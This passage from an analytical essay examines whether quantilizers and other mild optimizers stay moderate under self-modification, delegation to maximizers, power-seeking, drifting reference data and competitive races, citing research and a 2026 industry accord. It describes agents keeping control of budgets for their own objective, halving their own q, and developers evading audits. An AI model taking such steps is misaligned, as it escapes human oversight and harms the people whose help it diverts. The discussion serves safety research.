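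The agent could also become less mild through small changes that look routine. Suppose one in fifty reference plans includes halving q before dividing the budget, as an engineer might when tuning a system. Halving q from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the expected total to about 7,100, which beats most of the plans the quantilizer would otherwise choose from. The quantilizer therefore halves q about 82 percent of the time. The new agent faces the same choice and is about as likely to halve q again.

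Halving q a few times does little damage with the original reference distribution, because even q = 0.001 gives the animals only 7.7 percent. But if one reference plan in a thousand gives the animals everything, four halvings raise the chance of choosing such a plan from 10 percent to 100 percent.

### When delegation becomes ordinary

Delegating work to AI agents is becoming common, and some systems do it routinely. *A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling* (2026) describes a system in which a lead AI agent delegates modelling tasks. The researchers gave it the same drug-modelling task in nine writing styles to test whether wording mattered, and it delegated every time. In a reference distribution drawn from systems like this, delegation would be normal.

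Most delegation is harmless, but a record of harmless delegation can mislead a quantilizer, because handing a task to a narrow tool is very different from handing a budget to a maximizer. Suppose 5 percent of past budget holders let a program choose among grants that their staff had already approved, and none of those programs gave the animals everything. Now suppose the program has become capable enough to redesign the whole budget, and maximizes total welfare. "Let the program decide" still has a reference probability of 5 percent, but its expected total is now 100,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will always choose it, even though no past budget was extreme.

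The bound on hidden cost still holds, but ordinary behaviour has become dangerous, because 5 percent of people's usual actions would now lead to x = 1.

A designer could use only records from before such programs existed. The agent would then rarely delegate to them, but it would also miss later improvements in how people treat animals. Another approach is to define each option by the final split, regardless of who chooses it. Delegating to the maximizer then counts as choosing x = 1, which people almost never do, so the agent would rarely delegate to it. This requires the agent to predict what its delegate will do, which is hardest when the delegate is more capable than the agent.

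### Whether quantilizers seek power

An agent may also have reason to keep control for itself. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, examine when agents tend to seek power, by which they roughly mean keeping many outcomes within reach. Earlier work had shown this tendency in agents that choose the best option, and Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to agents that satisfice, quantilize or even choose the worst option.

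Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, in any of the six possible orders. A maximizer survives under four of the six, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

A quantilizer behaves similarly if its reference distribution gives each outcome a probability of one third. With q = 0.5, it picks the best outcome two thirds of the time and the second best one third of the time. Death is therefore likelier than survival only in the two of the six assignments where death is worth the most.

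Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this. Suppose one set of options contains n copies of a smaller set, meaning that swapping outcomes can turn the smaller set into n different parts of the larger one while leaving the overall options unchanged. Then, across all the ways to reassign any goal's values among the outcomes, the quantilizer favours the larger set in at least n times as many cases as it favours the smaller one.

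The theorem for quantilizers requires every option to be equally likely under the reference distribution, but in ordinary behaviour some options are much more likely than others. If death had a reference probability of 90 percent in the Pac-Man example, and the cherry and the apple had 5 percent each, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would be more likely to die than survive under all six assignments. Similarly, if people nearly always return control of a budget at the end of the year, a quantilizer that imitates them will rarely keep it.

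The theorem also describes a tendency across many possible goals, so it doesn't predict what an agent with one particular goal, such as an impartial welfare objective, will do. In the running example, though, keeping control of the budget would let the agent help more animals in later years, so keeping control would score higher on the objective than handing it back.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will make the tendency more common. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, another video game, an early learning method couldn't leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could lead it to explore the rest of the level. A method that explores better can pursue whatever its designers reward, including goals outside that room. They acknowledge that their results don't prove anyone will build an AI that takes power from people, and that the tendency needn't be worrying if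 the AI's goals match human interests.

### Many choices in a row

Even a quantilizer that never changes itself can depart further from ordinary behaviour as it makes more decisions. The limit of 1/q on how much likelier an option can become applies to each decision separately, so over n independent decisions the factors multiply:

Q(a₁)Q(a₂)…Q(aₙ) ≤ (1/q)ⁿ D(a₁)D(a₂)…D(aₙ)

With q = 0.01 and ten decisions, a quantilizer can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10^20 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

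How much this matters depends on how harms combine. If each decision does its own hidden harm and the harms add up, the total is still at most a hundred times the ordinary total. The larger factor applies when harm depends on the whole sequence. Suppose people can cope with one year in which the animals get more than 4.5 percent of the budget, but ten such years in a row cause a collapse. Under the reference distribution, each year has a 1 percent chance of such a share, so ten in a row have a chance of 10^-20. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses such a share every year, so it is certain to cause the collapse.

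A designer can restore the original bound by applying q once to whole ten-year plans. The agent then ranks sequences of ten budgets by their combined total and picks from the best 1 percent. Few people would be that generous ten years in a row, so the animals' average share falls from 5.5 to about 2 percent. The average yearly total falls from 6,445 to about 3,000, so the designer gives up most of the quantilizer's improvement on ordinary behaviour to get the stronger guarantee.

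### Limiting time instead of actions

An extension of quantilization avoids multiplying the factors if the hidden harm has a suitable form. It treats the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent chooses a policy, a rule for acting in each situation, instead of a single action.

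The extension assumes that each state has a hidden penalty, which is never negative. The penalty depends only on the state, and the total hidden cost is the average penalty over time, perhaps with later times counting for less. The designer also assumes that the policy people ordinarily follow has an average penalty of at most 1, on some chosen scale. The agent then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result:

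1. Let Z(s) be the share of time that the agent's policy spends in state s, and Z₀(s) the share that ordinary behaviour spends there.
2. In the worst case, all the hidden cost lies in one state. Its penalty can be as high as 1/Z₀(s) without raising the average penalty of ordinary behaviour above 1.
3. The agent's average penalty is then Z(s)/Z₀(s), which is how many times as long it spends in that state as people do.
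4. The worst state for the agent is the one where this ratio is largest. The best policy therefore maximizes:

average reward − η × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s))

The setting η determines how heavily hidden penalties count against reward. The environment limits how the agent can divide its time between states, so the agent no longer just picks from the best fraction of its options. It can still calculate a suitable policy in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, as it can for an ordinary optimal policy. If later rewards shrink by a fixed proportion at each step, at least one best policy depends only on the current state, though the agent may have to choose its actions at random.

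The assumption about cost covers harms that depend on history only if the state description records that history. In the ten-year example, each state would have to include the number of earlier generous years. An agent that can spend at most a hundred times as long in any state as people do would then almost never reach the tenth generous year. Without that count, all generous years look alike, and this limit does not protect against a long run of them.

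The same approach could limit delegation. If "a maximizer controls the budget" is a state, the formula penalizes an agent for bringing it about more often than people do. But the designer has to include that state in the model. Including more of the history in the states also brings the method closer to evaluating complete plans, which reduces performance.

### When the agent's choices become the reference

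So far we have assumed that the reference distribution stays fixed. But it may change if the agent's own decisions enter the record of ordinary behaviour, which is more likely if people keep the record up to date.

Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 divides the budget, and a model of ordinary behaviour then takes the agent's average share as its new average. The model keeps the same family of distributions, so if its average is m, the share x has density b(1 − x)^(b − 1) with b = 1/m − 1. The next average is:

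1 − (1 − m)q^(m/(1 − m))

| Round | Average share to animals | Humans helped on average | Average total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 1% | 990 | 1,990 |
| 1 | 5.5% | 945 | 6,445 |
| 2 | 28% | 723 | 28,440 |
| 3 | 88% | 124 | 87,760 |
| 4 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 | Almost 100,000 |

Each round looks moderate compared with the one before, but after four rounds the agent gives the animals practically everything, even though it never changed q, rewrote itself or delegated to a maximizer.

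A larger q only slows this down. With q = 0.1, the animals' share reaches 77 percent in the fourth round. With q = 0.5, where the agent just avoids the worse half of the plans, their share passes 50 percent in the eighth round.

The speed depends on how the model treats new data. In the table, the model spreads its predictions out again after every round, so they always include plans more generous than most the agent has just chosen. If the next reference distribution is instead exactly the distribution of the agent's last choices, each round only keeps the best 1 percent of what remains. The animals then get 38 percent after ten rounds and more than half by the fifteenth. If the agent can copy only specific plans from a finite record, the animals' share can never exceed their share in the most generous plan in that record.

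Including human decisions slows the drift but doesn't necessarily stop it. If nine tenths of every new record comes from people who behave as before, the agent's past choices still make up most of the top 1 percent, and the animals' share passes one half after almost thirty rounds. The designer can prevent this by leaving the agent's decisions out of the record. That becomes harder if people start to copy the agent, because their decisions then bring its choices back into the record.

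### Whether language models keep to balanced goals

If people hand more decisions to language models, it also matters whether they stay moderate when instructed to. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this with simple 100-step simulations. They ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each on every task. At every step, the model saw the full history and a separate reward for each objective, then replied with one or two numbers.

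The models mostly succeeded at keeping a single quantity near a target. With two such quantities, they often started well and then drove one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets of 100 for about forty steps, then began adding to one of them until it ended 227 above its target. In another run, the model added larger and larger amounts and finished almost 11,000 above the target.

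Another task resembles the running example more closely. At each step, the model could divide up to ten units between two objectives. Each further unit brought a smaller reward, and the model was penalized when the totals grew apart, so an even split was best in the long run. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, but from the eleventh step onwards it gave all ten to the same objective every time. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. A hint to balance the objectives improved performance, but such failures still occurred.

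Giving an agent a total with diminishing returns may not prevent extreme allocations. The rewards in this task already favoured balance, and the model still moved to an extreme. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may be part of the cause if it adds up rewards linearly, since a linear sum often favours putting everything into one objective. They propose training with rewards that have diminishing returns or peak at a target.

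The evidence is limited. Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for failures by hand and published selected examples without overall failure rates, and developers have since released much more capable models. The models they tested had no opportunity to change their own rules or choose successors, so the experiments are evidence about whether a delegate will follow a balanced goal, which is only part of reflective stability.

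*SimulCost* (2026) found a related problem when language models tuned physics simulations. The models were told that every attempt used more computation, but some kept searching for the best solution after reaching an acceptable one early. They were less efficient on average when the required accuracy was low, because they did more work than the easy tasks needed.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that their results may arise because a model copies its own recent actions instead of going back to its instructions. This would resemble the drift in the reference distribution, since each choice would make similar choices more likely. Replacing the full history with a short summary might help, but the model would then have less chance to learn from its earlier attempts.

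## Whether mild optimization survives competition

A mild optimizer that never changes itself or builds a maximizer can still lose out to rivals that optimize harder. Developers may lower q to keep up with one another, buyers may choose the stronger system, and agents that gather resources faster may come to hold most of them. The calculations from the running example are again illustrative.

### Lowering q to keep up

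In *Embedded Agency*, a designer chooses q by deciding how much hidden cost to accept. If ordinary behaviour has an average hidden cost of 10 units and the designer accepts up to 1,000, q is 0.01. A rival who accepts 2,000 can use q = 0.005 and get a higher score. The two designers differ only in their risk tolerance, which commercial pressure can easily change.

Suppose again that one reference plan in a thousand gives the animals everything. A developer starts at q = 0.1 and halves q after every ten decisions, as long as nothing has gone wrong.

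| q | Chance of an extreme allocation per decision | Chance of none in ten decisions | Average total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 90% | 5,209 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 82% | 6,831 |
| 0.025 | 4% | 66% | 9,388 |
| 0.0125 | 8% | 43% | 13,807 |

The developer has about an even chance of getting through the first three settings without an extreme allocation. Over those thirty decisions the typical total rises from about 4,250 to 5,600, so the developer sees only steady progress. But each halving doubles the risk of an extreme allocation, so four more raise it to 64 percent per decision, and the failure will seem sudden.

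A developer without rivals could stay at q = 0.1. But if a rival uses q = 0.05, a developer that stays at 0.1 offers an average total about a quarter lower than the rival's, and the rival's extra risk will probably not have caused a failure.

### Choosing the stronger system

Buyers add to this pressure if they judge an agent by its score. A foundation that wants the highest total welfare would get 6,445 units from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and 100,000 from a maximizer. The 1,000 people who could lose their help would prefer the quantilizer, but the foundation makes the choice. Similarly, the owner of an agent that earns money has reason to choose a maximizer if the owner keeps the profit and other people bear most of the hidden harm.

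A stronger system doesn't necessarily win every customer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies competing for a commercial prize that the first to arrive doesn't always win, for example because customers can switch to a later product. In the main version of the model, a company with a one-year lead over two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one third if all three are level. The 55 percent figure is an assumption fitted to a scenario, not a measurement of real customers. If customers do behave this way, mild systems could keep part of the market, but developers would still have a strong reason to make them less mild.

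### Growing more slowly

Even without developers or buyers, agents that gain resources faster end up with a larger share. Suppose a mild agent and a maximizer start with equal resources, which grow by 7 percent a year for the mild agent and 10 percent for the maximizer. After n years the mild agent's share is:

1.07ⁿ/(1.07ⁿ + 1.10ⁿ)

Suppose also that the mild agent, like the quantilizer with q = 0.01, gives humans 94.5 percent of what it has, and that the maximizer gives them nothing.

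| Years | Mild agent's share of resources | Humans' share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47% |
| 25 | 33% | 32% |
| 50 | 20% | 19% |
| 100 | 6% | 6% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The world approaches the extreme allocation even though the mild agent never changes how it divides its own budget.

After 100 years the mild agent has almost 870 times its starting wealth, even though its share has fallen, and the humans it supports could be very well off. The falling share matters most if the two agents compete for something fixed, such as land or energy, or if the richer agent can take what the other has.

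The result also depends on what causes the three-point gap. An agent that earns 10 percent but gives away about 2.7 percent of its wealth grows at 7 percent a year. It falls behind because of its giving, not because it optimizes mildly, and it could keep up by giving later.

### Competing fully and spending mildly

This suggests that an agent could gather resources as aggressively as its rivals do and be mild only when it spends them. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) considers the related idea that whatever strategy an AI with bad goals might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching one to gain about as much. The influence they gain is flexible, such as money or power, so they can later use it for whatever they value.

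Defenders of this idea imagine two civilizations spreading through space. One wants to fill space with happy lives, and the other only wants to expand. The first can travel at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to claim. Its probes would have to carry extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. The reachable universe is finite, so this disadvantage stays small.

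The argument shows that good values can put a civilization at little competitive disadvantage, but the happy civilization in the example still expands as hard as it can. A quantilizer's bound covers only the decisions in which it quantilizes. If an agent maximizes growth for fifty years and then quantilizes with q = 0.01 when dividing its wealth, the bound covers only the division. During those fifty years, the agent could drive people off their land or corrupt their governments if that made it richer.

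It would also help nobody in the meantime, and hardly any of the animals alive at the start would ever benefit. Waiting still looks attractive to any agent that counts future welfare fully, because at 10 percent a year, resources grow to about 117 times their original size in fifty years. It is also unclear when the agent should stop waiting, since each year it spends lets a rival that is still growing gain on it.

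An agent could also quantilize its investments. Suppose the expected returns of ordinary investment plans follow a bell curve with an average of 5 percent a year and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best 1 percent of these plans return about 10.3 percent on average, enough to keep up with the maximizer in the example. A maximizer that finds methods no human investor would think of could still pull ahead. And an agent that chooses a new plan every year faces the problem described earlier, that the factors of 1/q multiply over a series of decisions.

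In the discussion of the strategy-stealing post, the commenter Wei Dai raises a different difficulty. An AI that respects its user's wishes also respects the user's mistakes, and people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that pursues its own goals has neither problem. paulfchristiano replies that the user's wish can be broad, such as to make money and leave the user in control of it, so that the AI can work out the strategy itself. But such a wish gives the AI much more freedom than a reference distribution of ordinary behaviour does.

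The two also disagree about how much it matters if an AI cares more about the long run than people do. Such an AI will put more of its resources into long-run influence. paulfchristiano regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change how the competition works afterwards. Wei Dai answers that even a one-time advantage could make us lose much of the future's value.

### What racing models assume

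Several models describe when competitors would choose to be careful. None of them includes a quantilizer, but they show which features of a competition make restraint a disadvantage.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

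If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they find the equilibrium as follows:

1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε becomes more likely to win by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the team gains seε/μ.
3. The team already wins with probability 1/n, and in those cases the AI is now less safe. This costs ε/n.
4. No team wants to change its safety when the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(en). If this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

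They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

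In this model, more teams and more enmity usually make disaster more likely. But with μ = 4, e = 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, for example, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. But the teams choose their level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more favourable view of openness by letting two firms watch and respond to each other continuously. Each firm sets its speed anywhere from a full stop to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms'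 profits.

When the risk is low, the only equilibrium found is for both firms to race. When the risk is high, pacing replaces racing as an equilibrium, with the leader pausing to let safety or its rival catch up. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival responds.

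Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. If they start at the safety limit, racing is worse for them than keeping pace with safety only if it carries a disaster risk equivalent to more than 5 percent a year.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a game between two developers that are either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers earn 59 points each. An unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster, so it still expects 60.8 when the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Both developers being safe becomes an equilibrium only once the risk reaches about 52 percent. Both being unsafe remains an equilibrium until the risk reaches about 92 percent, because a safe developer facing an unsafe rival earns only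 5.4 points.

In all these models, the disaster also hurts the competitor that causes it, but an extreme allocation might not hurt the developer whose agent makes it. If an agent takes help away from 1,000 people and gives it to insects, its developer may lose nothing. The fear of a shared catastrophe would then give developers no reason to keep q high, unless the people who lose out can penalize them through the courts, the market or the law.

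### Agreements and inspection

An agreement could remove the pressure by holding every competitor to the same limit. Gan estimates how much this might achieve by modeling AI companies during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Safety research continues in the meantime, so slowing down usually reduces the risk.

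Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, meaning the risk per month added up over the whole period. A company that races accepts the delay only if:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.083. Under a rule common to all the companies, the threshold is just r, which is 33 times lower. The threshold falls because the rule includes the danger to every company, and slowing them all equally leaves each one's chance of the prize unchanged.

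| Competition | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, prize independent of speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario. Gan also chooses κ so that three companies race at that speed, so the model can't show whether real companies do. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

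One company acting alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one a common rule would bring.

Mildness may be more worthwhile for a developer who adopts it alone when each agent's harms fall only on the people its own budget serves. Suppose three agents each run a budget like the one in the running example, and only one is a quantilizer, with q = 0.01. The quantilizer still protects its own 1,000 people, who keep 945 units of help, while the other 2,000 lose everything. But if a maximizer can take over the other budgets, or cause a catastrophe that affects everyone, the quantilizer's restraint won't protect its own people for long.

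An agreement on q would also need inspection, which is easy in the running example. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes half its choices from the best 0.5 percent of reference plans, where the animals get more than about 5.2 percent. If a developer secretly halves q, all the choices come from that 0.5 percent. A compliant quantilizer would make ten such choices in a row only about once in a thousand times, so inspectors would soon become suspicious.

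However, real plans don't lie along a single line, and inspectors would have to agree with the developer on the reference distribution and on how to rank the plans in it. A developer could also use the agreed q only during inspections. So an agreement on computing power would probably be easier to check than one on q.

Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter unsafe behavior. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a repeated race in which teams share each round's income in proportion to their speed, but a team that others catch being unsafe earns nothing from that round. If there are two teams and being unsafe makes one twice as fast as the other, the unsafe team gets two thirds of the income when it isn't caught, compared with half when both are safe. Counting only that round's income, being unsafe stops paying once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in four. A large prize for finishing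 first would raise this threshold.

If two firms can't tell whether the other has stopped, an agreement to stop may fail even though both want it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that, when risk is high, prefer to stop only if their rivals do too. When they can't monitor each other perfectly, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give up first.

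In Gan's model, companies that immediately share every finding also slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none can get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publication would also let anyone run the same system with a smaller q, so it could slow the race without making any agent milder.

A single dominant actor would face no competition, so it could keep its agents mild indefinitely. But the outcome would then depend entirely on that actor's choice of objective, reference distribution and q. With several independent agents, a mistake by one affects only part of the world's resources.

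### Moderate agents as partners

Mild agents can also gain a competitive advantage if others prefer to deal with an agent that won't take everything. People might lend to a mild agent, trade with it or give it access to their data, but refuse to do so for a maximizer. In the growth example, these advantages would have to raise the mild agent's annual growth rate by three percentage points, or lower the maximizer's by the same amount, to keep their shares equal.

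Partners would have to know that the agent is mild, which brings back the problem of inspection. A maximizer could also behave moderately as long as it needed their help. It might even keep a binding promise to share, since a smaller share of a larger total can be worth more to it than fighting.

Some kinds of mild optimization are a handicap in bargaining. Suppose a satisficer needs 5,000 units for the animals and is negotiating with a rival over a budget that could produce 100,000. If the rival knows the threshold, it can offer 5 percent of the budget and keep the rest, because the satisficer has no reason to hold out for more. A quantilizer would bargain more like a skilled person, since its reference distribution includes people who reject unfair offers. But a rival that knows this distribution could design an offer to exploit it.

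Critics of moderation expect people with different values to run out of mutually beneficial trades eventually, after which maximizers will have more influence on the world. This depends on whether people settle their remaining disputes by agreed rules or by strength, and rules favour a moderate agent only while someone can enforce them against a maximizer.

### What developers did in 2026

Recent events offer some evidence of how AI companies respond to these pressures. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.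 Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms from competition.

These statements fit the models' prediction that a company may be willing to slow down if its rivals do too. They are weaker evidence that any company would accept a lasting disadvantage, because a company can support a joint slowdown without committing to slow down alone.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment, have an internal team check these controls, bring in an independent auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

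Gan argues that the accord therefore leaves the incentive to race unchanged, although audits could still reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety. If every company raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, or to about 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. The difference is so large partly because, without the speed limit, companies respond to the extra safety by speeding up. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

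A company's restraint is only an analogy for an agent's mildness. A company that slows its research limits how quickly its systems become more capable, whereas q limits how an existing system chooses among plans. The pace of its research therefore doesn't determine whether it releases a maximizer or a quantilizer. Customers, investors and courts can also change a company's behaviour in ways that have no counterpart in an agent's decision rule.

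Their conduct is most relevant to whether developers would keep q high when lowering it would help them compete. It is much weaker evidence of whether an agent would stay mild once built, or whether faster-growing agents would displace it. Even a company that fully followed the accord could release an agent that chooses x = 1, giving the animals everything. That choice would pass an audit that checked only whether the agent pursued its stated objective.
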